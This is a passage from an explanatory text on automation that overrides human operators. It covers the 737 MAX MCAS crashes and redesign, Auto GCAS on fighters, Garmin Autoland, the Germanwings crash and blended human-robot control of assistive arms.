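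Airbus had already offered a modification that let a pilot disconnect the autopilot in this mode by pushing the column, but the airline had not yet installed it on this aircraft. The modification would have let the pilot override the autopilot when he tried to. Once the stabilizer was far out of position, someone had to trim it back as well as disconnect the autopilot.

### What MCAS was for and how it worked

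The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) created a similar conflict in the opposite direction. *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) explains that Boeing added it because of the MAX's engines, which are larger than the previous 737's and mounted higher and farther forward. Near a stall or in a very tight turn, the engines make the column feel lighter than US regulations allow. MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down in those conditions so that the pilot has to pull harder. It was therefore meant to oppose the pilot a little, in manoeuvres that airline passengers almost never experience.

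The original logic ran as follows:

1. MCAS could act only with the autopilot off and the flaps fully up.
2. The flight computer in charge read the angle of attack from the sensor on its own side of the nose. The left and right computers normally took turns from flight to flight.
3. If the angle exceeded a threshold that varied with Mach number, the computer moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second. One command could move it up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, and less at high speed, where the stabilizer has more effect.
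4. Once the angle fell far enough, the computer moved the stabilizer back.
5. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switches on the control wheel, MCAS stopped. When the pilot let go, it reset, and if the angle still read high five seconds later, it issued a new command.

The fifth step made sense if pilots always trimmed the aircraft fully back to neutral before letting go, as Boeing assumed they would. But the reset followed a trim input of any length, even a brief tap.

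On every 737, switches under the control column cut off trim that opposes the pilot's pull or push, so pulling back normally stops the stabilizer from moving nose-down. MCAS could make the column heavier only by moving the stabilizer nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing also disabled the switch for pulling back while MCAS was active. Pulling back, the most natural reaction to a dropping nose, therefore no longer stopped the trim that was causing the drop.

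### How small commands add up

A full command took 2.5 divided by 0.27, or about 9.3 seconds. The pilots' own electric trim was slower. On the Lion Air flight described below, eight seconds of nose-up trim moved the stabilizer 1.6 degrees, a rate of 0.2 degrees per second. If the pilot lets each command run its course and then trims nose-up for $t_p$ seconds, the net nose-down movement per cycle is

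$$\Delta = 2.5 - 0.2\,t_p$$

and the cycle lasts $9.3 + t_p + 5$ seconds, including the five-second wait. The table applies this to a sensor that keeps reading high, at a speed low enough for MCAS to use its full 2.5 degrees.

| Pilot's nose-up trim in each cycle | Length of cycle | Net nose-down movement per cycle | After three cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 15.3 seconds | 2.3° | 6.9° |
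| 3 seconds | 17.3 seconds | 1.9° | 5.7° |
| 6 seconds | 20.3 seconds | 1.3° | 3.9° |
| 12.5 seconds | 26.8 seconds | 0° | 0° |

With the invented elevator limit of 7.5 degrees from earlier, a pilot who trimmed for one second at a time would run out of elevator during the fourth activation, less than 50 seconds after the first began. Short corrections were worse in the long run than none, because using the trim switches reset the system and let it activate again. A pilot who never touched the switches would have faced only one command.

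A pilot could also interrupt MCAS early, but to reverse the stabilizer movement, the pilot then had to trim for about 1.35 times as long as MCAS had run. Neither the rate limit nor the limit on each command capped the total movement. The FAA notes that each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount regardless of its current position.

### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a replacement left angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor read 21 degrees too high, and nobody noticed. The captain's stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, ran throughout the next flight, to Jakarta. The captain gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were correct. An extra pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was descending.

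The captain then noticed the stabilizer moving nose-down by itself after each of the first officer's trim inputs. He set the stabilizer trim switches on the centre console to "cutout", which removed power from the trim motor. When he restored power, the nose-down trim soon returned, so he cut the power again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, he reported the conflicting speed and altitude readings and a warning light, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches.

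The next morning the same aircraft left Jakarta as flight 610 with 189 people on board. The stick shaker began as the nosewheel left the runway. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The "AOA DISAGREE" message, which indicates that the angle-of-attack sensors conflict, did not appear because a software error had tied it to an optional gauge that Lion Air had not bought.

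When the crew raised the flaps, the stabilizer moved nose-down for about ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, which kept MCAS from acting for more than two and a half minutes. Then the flaps went back up, with no discussion on the voice recording. The pilots had no reason to connect the flaps with the trim, since neither their manual nor their training mentioned MCAS.

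For the next five minutes, the captain answered nearly every nose-down command with several seconds of nose-up trim, and the aircraft stayed near 5,000 feet. Over the whole flight, the recorder captured at least 26 automatic nose-down commands with the flaps up and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the crew. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist, read it aloud and answered air traffic controllers, who kept assigning new headings. Neither pilot identified the problem as a runaway stabilizer.

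The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The stabilizer was at about 5 units, on a scale where zero is fully nose-down and each unit is one degree. Over most of the next minute, automatic trim ran nose-down for about 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about ten, leaving the stabilizer at 0.3 units. The first officer was pulling with 93 pounds (42 kg) of force when the aircraft entered its final dive. It hit the sea less than a minute after the first of those trim commands, and nobody survived.

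Until late in the flight, the crew could have saved the aircraft by trimming fully back to neutral and then using the cutout switches. Extending the flaps would also have stopped MCAS. But the runaway-stabilizer checklist described continuous movement, and this trim stopped when the pilot used his trim switch and then started again, so a pilot could easily have thought the switch was working.

### Ethiopian 302

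On 7 November 2018, the FAA issued an emergency directive telling crews to respond to this kind of nose-down trim with the runaway-stabilizer procedure. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. Soon after takeoff, the left angle-of-attack sensor read 74.5 degrees while the right one read 15.3. The captain's stick shaker started, and after the autopilot disconnected with the flaps up, MCAS began pushing the nose down.

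Unlike the Lion Air crew on the accident flight, these pilots used the cutout switches. The next automatic command did not move the stabilizer, so the switches had stopped MCAS. But the switches had also disabled the pilots' electric trim, which used the same motor as MCAS, while the stabilizer was still well out of position.

That left the manual trim wheel beside the pilots' knees, which moves the stabilizer through cables and a long screw. The crew could not turn it enough. The engines were still near takeoff power, and the aircraft had passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots. Air loads grow with the square of speed, so they are about 1.85 times as large at 340 knots as at 250. Pulling the column back to keep the nose up also added to the load on the stabilizer's screw, making the wheel harder to turn. Pilots can relieve this load by easing the column forward, trimming as the nose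 drops and then pulling again, but the aircraft loses height each time, and flight 302 had little height to lose.

The crew restored electric power and made two brief nose-up inputs. About five seconds later MCAS issued another command, and the aircraft dived into the ground about six minutes after takeoff, killing everyone on board.

The FAA later required Boeing to analyse and test the force needed to turn the trim wheel, and found it acceptable up to the maximum operating speed. The Ethiopian crew were flying faster than that, so this finding does not show that they could have turned the wheel. The finding supports the advice in the revised checklists to slow down before trimming by hand.

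### The redesign

Aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after the second accident. The FAA identified seven safety issues, required a change for each, and let the aircraft return to service in November 2020.

| FAA safety issue | Required change |
|---|---|
| 1. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor | The software compares both sensors |
| 2. Releasing the trim switch let MCAS act again | MCAS acts only once in each period of high angle of attack |
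| 3. Repeated commands could overpower the elevator | A limit on total movement leaves the column enough control |
| 4. Crews could not manage the trim and the many alerts | Boeing revised or added eight procedures and new training |
| 5. The message about conflicting sensors needed an optional gauge | The message works on every MAX |
| 6. A rare computer fault could also move the stabilizer wrongly | The two flight computers check each other's trim commands |
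| 7. A repair shop supplied a miscalibrated sensor | Repairers make an independent final check, and airlines test both sensors before an aircraft returns to service |

The software now turns MCAS off for the rest of the flight if the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. They differed by about 21 degrees on Lion Air 610 and 59 degrees on Ethiopian 302, so this check would probably have stopped MCAS on both flights. The software can't determine which of the two sensors is wrong, but it can still turn MCAS off, because the aircraft is safer without MCAS than with a false activation.

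A second check handles smaller errors. The software takes the left reading, the right reading and its own previous result, and uses the middle value. If the previous result and the left reading are both 3 degrees and the right reading jumps to 8, the result stays at 3. But two sensors that are wrong by similar amounts would pass both checks, much as the frozen sensors did on the Lufthansa A321. MCAS can still run on one sensor if the aircraft detects an electrical failure in the other. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because the other limits would still apply.

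The change for the second issue removes the cycle that brought down both aircraft. Pressing the trim switch now pauses MCAS. It may resume after the pilot releases the switch, but its total nose-down movement during one period of high angle of attack cannot exceed that of a single command, which is at most 2.5 degrees. MCAS can act again only after the measured angle has fallen well below the threshold. If a sensor stays stuck at a high reading, the total therefore cannot exceed 2.5 degrees, however often the pilot trims.

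To address the third issue, the software compares the stabilizer's current position with its position when MCAS first acted. If the difference reaches a preset limit, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. Boeing set the limit so that pilots could still hold level flight with the column, without using the trim or cutout switches. In the notation used earlier, the limit keeps $i$ safely below $\delta_{max}/k$. The FAA does not expect MCAS to reach the limit, because the other changes should stop it sooner.

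The sixth issue, which Boeing and the FAA found during the review, was that a fault inside one flight computer could drive the stabilizer the wrong way even without a false sensor reading. Each computer now calculates what the trim command should be and compares it with the other's output. If the two commands differ for a total of one second, the computer that detects the difference blocks the other's trim commands. At MCAS's rate, the stabilizer would move only about a quarter of a degree in that time.

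The FAA also sought a second opinion from experts who had not worked on the original certification. In the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), they concluded that the new design was compliant and safe to return to service once Boeing and the regulator had completed 11 tasks. They also recommended special trim training for pilots of every 737 model and suggested considering it for other airliners. They proposed giving the airspeed-disagreement alert a suitable priority so that pilots know what to deal with first, but this still needed a longer-term solution when the MAX returned.

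Boeing said the software changes would prevent the flight control conditions on Lion Air 610 from ever happening again. There is strong evidence that they would prevent that specific fault, because three separate changes would each have interrupted the sequence. Boeing's claim that the conditions will never recur is harder to justify, because it depends on the new software behaving as designed and on engineers having thought of every relevant fault, when they missed the computer fault the first time.

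### How much the crews could have done

The investigating bodies do not dispute that MCAS pushed the nose down on false data, but they disagree about how much the pilots, their training and the airlines' maintenance contributed to the crashes.

Indonesia's investigators identified nine contributing factors, according to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), and saw Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that would not have happened without other failures. The accident archive BAAA reproduces two of these factors. The previous crew left information out of the log that the engineers and the next crew needed, and the accident crew did not manage the alerts, MCAS activations and radio calls effectively. The investigators linked the accident crew's performance to the difficulty of the situation and to weaknesses in flying, checklist use and communication that the pilots had shown in training.

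In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators gave the probable cause of the crash as repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS after a false sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes that report as blaming Boeing alone.

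The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the report. It agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures that existed then. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the sensor's failure to electrical problems, while the NTSB found that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off its vane. The NTSB also called Ethiopia's finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had sent information to every MAX operator four months before the crash.

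France's accident investigation agency, the BEA, joined the American criticism and attributes the accident to several causes. The heading of its *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* lists damage to the sensor, inappropriate crew actions and the activation of MCAS before the loss of control.

The American and French argument has some merit. The Ethiopian crew left the engines near takeoff power, and the resulting high speed made the trim wheel much harder to turn. They also used the cutout switches before trimming the stabilizer back to neutral. A crew that had reduced thrust and trimmed fully first would probably have had a flyable aircraft. But this means a crew could disconnect the trim motor, the central step of the procedure, and still lose control because of the order and timing of the other steps. The Ethiopian crew also had to do all this at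 low altitude, with a false stall warning shaking the control column.

The flight from Denpasar is the best evidence that a crew could cope. After the Lion Air accident, the FAA concluded from it that an average crew with no prior warning could diagnose the fault and handle it with existing procedures. One flight was weak support for that conclusion, especially since a third pilot was in the cockpit. Of the three crews in these events, one landed safely. Three flights are too few to estimate how often other crews would have succeeded, but they are enough to show that the crew's response was an unreliable safeguard.

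The FAA changed its standard accordingly after the second accident. Safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure could no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Under this standard, a design that needs a fast and complete response from the pilot is still at fault when the pilot doesn't give one. The FAA also required better training, but left the airlines' maintenance and the quality of their training to other organisations.

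## Systems that take over in an emergency and hand back control

The FAA's new standard for the 737 MAX allows for a crew that responds slowly. But a pilot who has fainted cannot respond at all, so a warning or a heavier control column does not help. Some systems handle this case by taking control, flying the aircraft out of danger and handing control back. The best documented is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on the F-16 fighter since 2014. Like the other systems described here, it is rule-based.

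Fighter pilots faint because hard turns drain blood from the brain. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. A jet in a steep dive can lose more than four kilometres of height in that time. Other pilots fly undamaged jets into the ground because they lose track of which way is up or are concentrating on a target. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions.

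### How Auto GCAS works

A jet diving at a hillside is not yet in trouble if it can still pull up in time. Auto GCAS therefore tests the escape path rather than the path the jet is on. Skoog, in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out the parts of a loop that runs throughout the flight:

1. The software takes the jet's position, speed, attitude, weight and available thrust, and calculates the path it would follow if a recovery began now. That path includes a short delay, a roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and a climb.
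2. It scans a stored digital map of the terrain, sorts the heights by distance and keeps the highest point in each distance band. This gives a two-dimensional outline of the ground.
3. It compares the escape path with the outline, allowing for errors in both. If the path clears the ground, the software does nothing and the loop starts again.
4. When the escape path is about to touch the outline, an autopilot with high authority takes control, rolls the jet upright and pulls about 5 g.
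5. Once the jet is clear, the autopilot returns control to the pilot.

Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as takeover approaches. A pilot who feels disoriented can also start the recovery by hand.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* recounts the rescue of a student who fainted in a turn of more than 8 g. The F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while the instructor called over the radio for the student to recover. With less than four seconds left, the jet rolled upright and climbed. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes what appears to be the same flight and adds that the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder on the stick.

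Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, also says that the pilot can override the system. This barely reduces the protection for a pilot who faints, since an unconscious pilot will not use the override. However, a recovery takes only seconds and a faint lasts longer, so the autopilot may hand back control to someone who cannot yet fly. The software keeps running and can start another recovery if the jet sinks towards the ground again.

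### Why avoiding a collision ranks last

Auto GCAS exists to avoid collisions, but its designers ranked that last of its three rules, after "do no harm" and "do not impede the pilot." According to Shapiro, the first rule means that the system must not make the jet lose control or exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot. The second means that it must leave the pilot free to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and hold close formation.

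Because the rules come in this order, the software should not take control if an internal check finds the position or terrain data doubtful, even though the aircraft may be heading for a real mountain. Skoog's version of the first rule permits a manoeuvre only with reasonable certainty that it will not make matters worse. The original MCAS, which moved the stabilizer on data from a single sensor, would have failed that test. Under the second rule, Auto GCAS must wait until almost the last moment, which leaves little room for an error in the map or a weaker pull than the software predicted. By design, it therefore cannot prevent some crashes. The developers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of ground collision in the historical record.

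The case for accepting those losses rests on what pilots did with earlier systems. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* that pilots quickly learned to ignore ground-collision warnings, or switched the systems off, because so many warnings were unnecessary. A system can't prevent collisions while it is off, so a late-acting system can prevent more overall if pilots leave it on more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early-acting system would prevent 99% of collisions but pilots leave it on for only 60% of their flying. It prevents about 59% of collisions overall. A late-acting system that would prevent 95%, and that pilots leave on 98% of the time, prevents about 93%.

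The ranking depends on that difference in use. If pilots could not switch the system off, the argument would be weaker, though an unnecessary 5 g pull-up could still ruin an attack or make a jet collide with another in its formation.

### The nuisance budget

The designers needed to know when a fit pilot would already have pulled up, so that the system would not take over before then. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how this was measured. Pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up manually when they reached their comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended.

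The system has to take over after the point at which the pilot would recover unaided, but before the last point at which a maximum-performance recovery clears the ground. An earlier takeover is a nuisance activation, and a later one is too late to prevent a crash. The time between the two points is the nuisance budget, and every uncertainty in the jet's position, the terrain heights and the autopilot's precision has to fit inside it.

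Earlier efforts had used height above the ground as the measure, and the height-loss formula from the discussion of China Airlines 006 shows why this works badly. The table applies the formula to a jet flying at 250 metres per second and pulling 5 g, ignoring the roll and the time the pull takes to build up. The dives and the pilots' threshold of two seconds before the last possible moment are invented.

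| Dive angle | Height the pull-up needs | Height at the pilots' two-second threshold | Effect of a fixed trigger at 300 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 24 m | 111 m | Acts 6.4 seconds before the last moment, a nuisance |
| 25° | 148 m | 359 m | Acts 1.4 seconds before, inside the budget |
| 45° | 450 m | 804 m | Acts 0.8 seconds too late |

No single trigger height suits all three dives. Raising the trigger to 804 metres would save the jet in the steep dive, but the system would then act about 18 seconds early in the shallow one. A two-second threshold works for all three because the time calculation already includes the jet's speed, dive angle and ability to pull up. Lyons and colleagues report that one equation could approximate the timing and that the timing criterion stays the same for every type of aircraft.

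Pilots also pulled up earlier when they were less sure of the situation, as in turbulence or poor visibility. Test pilots who expect a mountain will probably fly closer to it before pulling up than a tired squadron pilot would at night. That bias makes nuisance activations rarer for ordinary pilots but delays the rescue.

### Test results and saves

The Air Force spent 22 years developing the system on a research F-16 before the F-16 fleet received it. Skoog counts more than 2,500 automatic recoveries with over 40 evaluation pilots, and says the system saved the research aircraft from a crash in 1995.

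The later test campaign flew jets towards smooth ground and mountains, in dives of up to 90 degrees. The team measured danger as "available reaction time", how long the recovery could be delayed before it was too late. First runs left at least four seconds. For runs that recreated accidents, the crew then reduced the margin to three seconds, then two, then no less than 1.5, stopping sooner if they reached their comfort threshold. *TSM Theory and Practice* later built on this measure to set safety margins for test dives in other aircraft.

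Shapiro reports that by the end of testing in 2010, the team had made 103 flights and recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent trials, the true failure rate in such conditions would be below about 0.2%, with 95% confidence. This figure is weak evidence of how the system would perform in conditions the team did not test, such as with a badly wrong map.

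Published counts of saves since 2014 differ slightly. AFRL reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots after a save in July 2020, and its later, undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Aviationist cites a 2022 Air Force figure of 12 F-16s and three F-22s, which no other count supports. The Air Force had predicted from past accident rates that the system would save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service life, so by any of these counts it has already saved more than predicted.

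Organisations that developed or bought the system identify saves by judging what would have happened without it. That judgement is easy for a student who was unconscious four seconds from the ground. Other cases may be less clear, but even if a few pilots would have recovered unaided, the saves are much stronger evidence for overriding the pilot than the experiments on airliner limits are.

### What the fighter system cannot do

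Auto GCAS protects against collisions with the ground but not with other aircraft. AFRL attributes about 24% of F-16 losses to mid-air collisions. A combined system covering both flew successfully in tests in 2017, but it needs a fast, encrypted data link between aircraft, and the link used in the tests was not fit for service.

Air & Space Forces Magazine notes that Auto GCAS is purely a software update, but older F-16s had analog flight control computers with no software to change. Pilots can also rely on the system too heavily. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot who believes Auto GCAS will always prevent a crash may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool.

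A large transport aircraft can't copy the manoeuvre because it can't roll and climb like a fighter. Trombetta (2016), in *Multi-Trajectory Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with Flight Tests (Project Have ESCAPE)*, tested software that keeps calculating three or five escape paths, some of which turn left or right. It waits until every path leads to a collision, less a time margin, and then flies the one that stays clear longest. Tests in a Learjet flying against simulated terrain suggested that three paths are enough if all of them include a climb. The extra paths also benefit the pilot, because the software leaves the controls alone as long as one path is clear.

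### The US Navy's plans

The Navy and Marine Corps are only now following the Air Force in adopting such a system. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) describes the Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System, which the Navy developed for the Marines' older F/A-18 Hornets after several fatal crashes between 2010 and 2016. The system first gives visual and audible warnings. If the pilot does not respond, it levels the wings, pulls up and returns control at a safe altitude. These jets have manual throttles, so the system can steer but cannot add power.

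Two squadrons flew 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025, including 16 over desert and mountains solely to check for nuisance activations. Across 177 test points, they found minor anomalies but none that required a design change. The Navy planned to begin fitting the system to the fleet in 2026.

The Navy's newer Super Hornets and Growlers are to get Auto GCAS. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reported an $18 million budget request for the work and a search for new map and flight control software. This suggests that the Navy would not simply transfer the Air Force's version. In September 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported that installation would begin.

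### Garmin Autoland

All these systems are designed for a pilot who will soon be able to fly again. Garmin, an American avionics company, designed Autoland for emergencies in which nobody on board will be able to fly. It takes over for the rest of the flight, and is mainly for small aircraft with one pilot and passengers who can't fly. The FAA first approved it in 2020, on a single-engine Piper.

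Anyone on board can start Autoland by pressing a guarded button. On suitably equipped aircraft it can also start by itself, for example after a loss of cabin pressure, or if the pilot does not respond after the autopilot has levelled a straying aircraft. The software picks an airport, taking account of weather, fuel, terrain and runway length. It announces the emergency by radio, tells the passengers what is happening, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. The pilot can stop Autoland and take back control by pressing the autopilot disconnect button on the control wheel.

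Autoland was first used from start to finish in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. A twin-engine Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged automatically because cabin pressure had fallen too low. The system radioed controllers that the pilot was incapacitated, but both pilots were conscious, and either could have cancelled Autoland with one button press.

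The pilots left the system in control and watched it fly to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and land safely. The aircraft's operator said they did so because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, did not know why the cabin had lost pressure, and could only leave the system fully engaged or turn it off completely.

The flight shows that Autoland can complete a landing in bad conditions outside a test programme, but one flight can't establish how reliable the system is. The activation was also a false positive, since the pilots were not incapacitated. The error did no harm because the pilots could still override the system and had good reasons to leave it engaged.

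### How a machine can detect an unfit pilot

The King Air's sensors measured cabin pressure but did not monitor the pilots. Low pressure is a good reason to suspect that a pilot is losing consciousness, because a person without oxygen at 35,000 feet can think clearly for only roughly 30 to 60 seconds. But a pressure sensor cannot detect whether the pilots have put on their masks.

If the computer sounds an alert and nobody presses a button, the pilot is probably unconscious or absent. Such a check could have helped on Helios Airways flight 522, a Boeing 737 that failed to pressurise as it climbed from Cyprus in August 2005. The pilots passed out, and the autopilot flew on until the fuel ran low and the engines stopped. All 121 people on board died. The pilots had been silent for more than two hours, ample time for an automatic system to establish that nobody was flying and to descend.

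There is no time to question the pilot of a fighter four seconds from the ground, so Auto GCAS does not assess the pilot's condition. A fit pilot would have started to recover by the test pilots' recovery points, so passing them is strong evidence that something is wrong, whether the pilot has fainted, is disoriented or is looking at a target. In terms of the earlier calculation, the machine acts only where $r$, the fraction of conflicts in which the operator is wrong, is close to 1.

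Sensors on the pilot's body could detect closed eyes or a slack grip, but a pilot can be awake and still unfit to fly. A pilot short of oxygen may feel well and press the right button while making dangerous errors, and a fully alert pilot may intend to crash.

### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf at 38,000 feet with 150 people on board. When the captain left the cockpit, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet. The aircraft descended for about ten minutes and hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing everyone. The BEA concluded that he had acted deliberately.

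It would have been hard to identify Lubitz with any test for unconsciousness, because he adjusted the selected speed several times during the descent and the voice recorder picked up his breathing. He did not answer the controllers or the captain, who was trying to break down the door, but pilots sometimes miss calls. The A320's hard limits did not stop him because he never approached a stall, a steep bank or an excessive load. The terrain warning sounded in the last half-minute but could not take control of the aircraft.

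The most modest remedy would be an autopilot that rejects target altitudes below the terrain ahead. That would have blocked the method he used, and an honest pilot would rarely need the lost option. But he could have disconnected the autopilot and pushed the stick forward. An automatic pull-up that he could not cancel would have countered that for a while, and the delay might have helped the captain. To stop a pilot with enough time, though, the machine would also have to guard the engines, the fuel and the electrical supply. That would amount to a lasting lockout of the pilot rather than a few seconds of automatic flying.

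The rate of false takeovers matters as much as whether such a lockout works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one flight in ten million has a pilot who intends to crash it, and that the detector always catches this but also wrongly flags a fit pilot on one flight in 100,000. There would then be 100 false takeovers for each real case, so the system would save lives on balance only if fewer than one false takeover in 100 ended in a comparable crash. An Autoland that the crew can cancel might meet that standard. Removing the cancel button makes it harder to meet, because a crew whose computers were receiving false data, as on the Lufthansa A321, could no longer switch off the unit supplying it.

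Auto GCAS is a weak argument for letting a machine override a hostile pilot. Pilots can override it or switch it off, and its success depends on their wanting it to work. A system meant to prevent a deliberate crash like that of Germanwings Flight 9525 could not give the pilot either option.

The other objection is that someone could seize the system. If people on the ground can take control from a pilot, an attacker who breaks into the radio link or a hostile employee at the ground station might take control of a whole fleet. A system that stays entirely on board avoids the link but still depends on position data, and false satellite signals could make it react to a mountain that isn't there. The cockpit door on flight 9525 was also a safeguard. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, but the design let whoever was inside refuse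 entry, and on that flight the door kept out the captain.

Boeing received a US patent in 2006 for an anti-hijacking autopilot that nobody on board could switch off once it had engaged. No airline is known to have put one into service. After the Germanwings crash, the BEA's recommendations focused on pilots' mental health, when doctors may break confidentiality, and how the fear of losing their licences leads pilots to hide illnesses.

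## Mixing human and machine commands in robots

Auto GCAS takes full control for a few seconds and then returns it. An assistive robot arm more often adds its own commands to the user's throughout the task, because the arm is hard to steer manually. The arm may have seven joints while the joystick moves in only two or three directions, and the user may have a disability that makes the joystick hard to hold steady. The evidence on such robots comes from small laboratory studies, simulations and mathematics rather than from years of service.

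### The blending rule

The weighted sum introduced earlier blends the two commands:

$$u = (1-a)\,u_h + a\,u_m$$

For a robot arm, the user's command $u_h$, the machine's command $u_m$ and the result $u$ are velocities, and $a$ is the machine's share. At $a = 1$ the rule multiplies the user's command by zero, so the joystick no longer affects the arm, although it still moves and its sensors still work.

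The user can be locked out well before $a$ reaches 1. To hold the arm still, the user has to command $a/(1-a)$ times the machine's speed in the opposite direction, which is an equal speed when $a$ is 0.5 and four times the speed when $a$ is 0.8. If the software caps both commands at the same top speed and the machine is running at that speed, the machine's command outweighs the user's whenever $a$ is above 0.5, so a user with "20% of the control" may be unable to stop the arm.

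Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, prove that, apart from a few contrived exceptions, blending cannot trap the arm at a standstill, because some user input always gets it moving. The proof does not rule out an arm that moves steadily towards the wrong cup with $a = 1$, since that arm is not at a standstill.

### Two safe commands that add up to a collision

Suppose a wheeled robot is heading for a post. The user steers 10 degrees to the right of it and the machine steers 10 degrees to the left. Either command alone would clear the post. With equal weights, and counting right as positive, the robot's heading is

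$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 0$$

and it drives straight into the post.

Unequal weights may not prevent a collision. If the post blocks every heading within 6 degrees of straight ahead, the robot hits it for any $a$ between 0.2 and 0.8. A rule that gradually raises $a$ as the software's confidence about the user's goal increases could pass through that whole range.

Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, attributes the fault to the assumption that the operator and the machine each have only one possible plan. Passing on either side would have suited both, but the average of the two plans suits neither. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) still describes this kind of blending as one of the most widely used methods and warns of the same failure.

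One fix is to ignore any human command that would lead to a collision. Trautman uses a thought experiment to show how this can fail. A crowd is waiting for an elevator, and the operator hears the signal that it is coming. The operator knows the crowd will soon clear a path to the service elevator behind it, so he or she steers the robot straight ahead. The collision check rejects the command because people are still in the way, and the robot edges along the wall until the moving crowd traps it. A safety filter that changed the command as little as possible would interfere less, but it would also depend on sensors that missed what the operator heard.

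Trautman's own method keeps several possible futures for the operator, the robot and the surroundings, gives each combination a probability and follows the most probable one. In the post example, the operator and robot might both pass on the right. He reports a proof that the method is optimal, but the proof takes the model's probabilities as given. He illustrates the method with thought experiments rather than trials.

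### How a robot infers the goal

To calculate $u_m$, the software needs to know what the user is reaching for. It could assume the nearest object, but a hand often passes one object on its way to another. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore compare the user's path so far with the best path to each object:

$$P(G \mid \text{path}) \propto P(G)\,e^{-(C_{past} + C_{left} - C_{direct})}$$

$P(G)$ is the probability of goal $G$ before the user moves. $C_{past}$ is the cost of the path so far, $C_{left}$ is the cost of the best path from here to the goal, and $C_{direct}$ is the cost of the best path from the start. The sum in the exponent is the size of the detour if $G$ is the real goal, and a larger detour makes $G$ less likely.

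Suppose the hand has moved 30 cm. A cup is now 20 cm away and was 35 cm from the hand's starting point, so going there would mean a detour of 15 cm. A bottle is 40 cm away and was 69 cm from the starting point, a detour of only 1 cm. If both goals began equally likely and each 10 cm of detour makes a goal less likely by a factor of about 2.7, the bottle now has a probability of about 80%, even though the cup is nearer.

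The formula assumes that people move roughly efficiently, but some of the users whom Dragan and Srinivasa watched moved one joint at a time, which can look like a detour whichever object they want. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) avoids another error by applying Bayes' rule only to the user's inputs. If the robot's own motion counted as evidence, each movement it made towards the cup would raise the estimated probability that the user wanted the cup, and the robot could become confident in what began as a weak guess.

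### Why confidence sets the weight

A large machine share saves the user effort if the guess is right, but makes the user work against the robot if it is wrong. It therefore makes sense for $a$ to rise with the probability that the guess is right. A simple stand-in for that probability is $c = \max(0, 1 - d/D)$, where $d$ is the distance from the hand to the predicted object and $D$ is the distance beyond which the robot gives no help. If $D$ is 40 cm and the hand is 10 cm from the cup, $c$ is 0.75.

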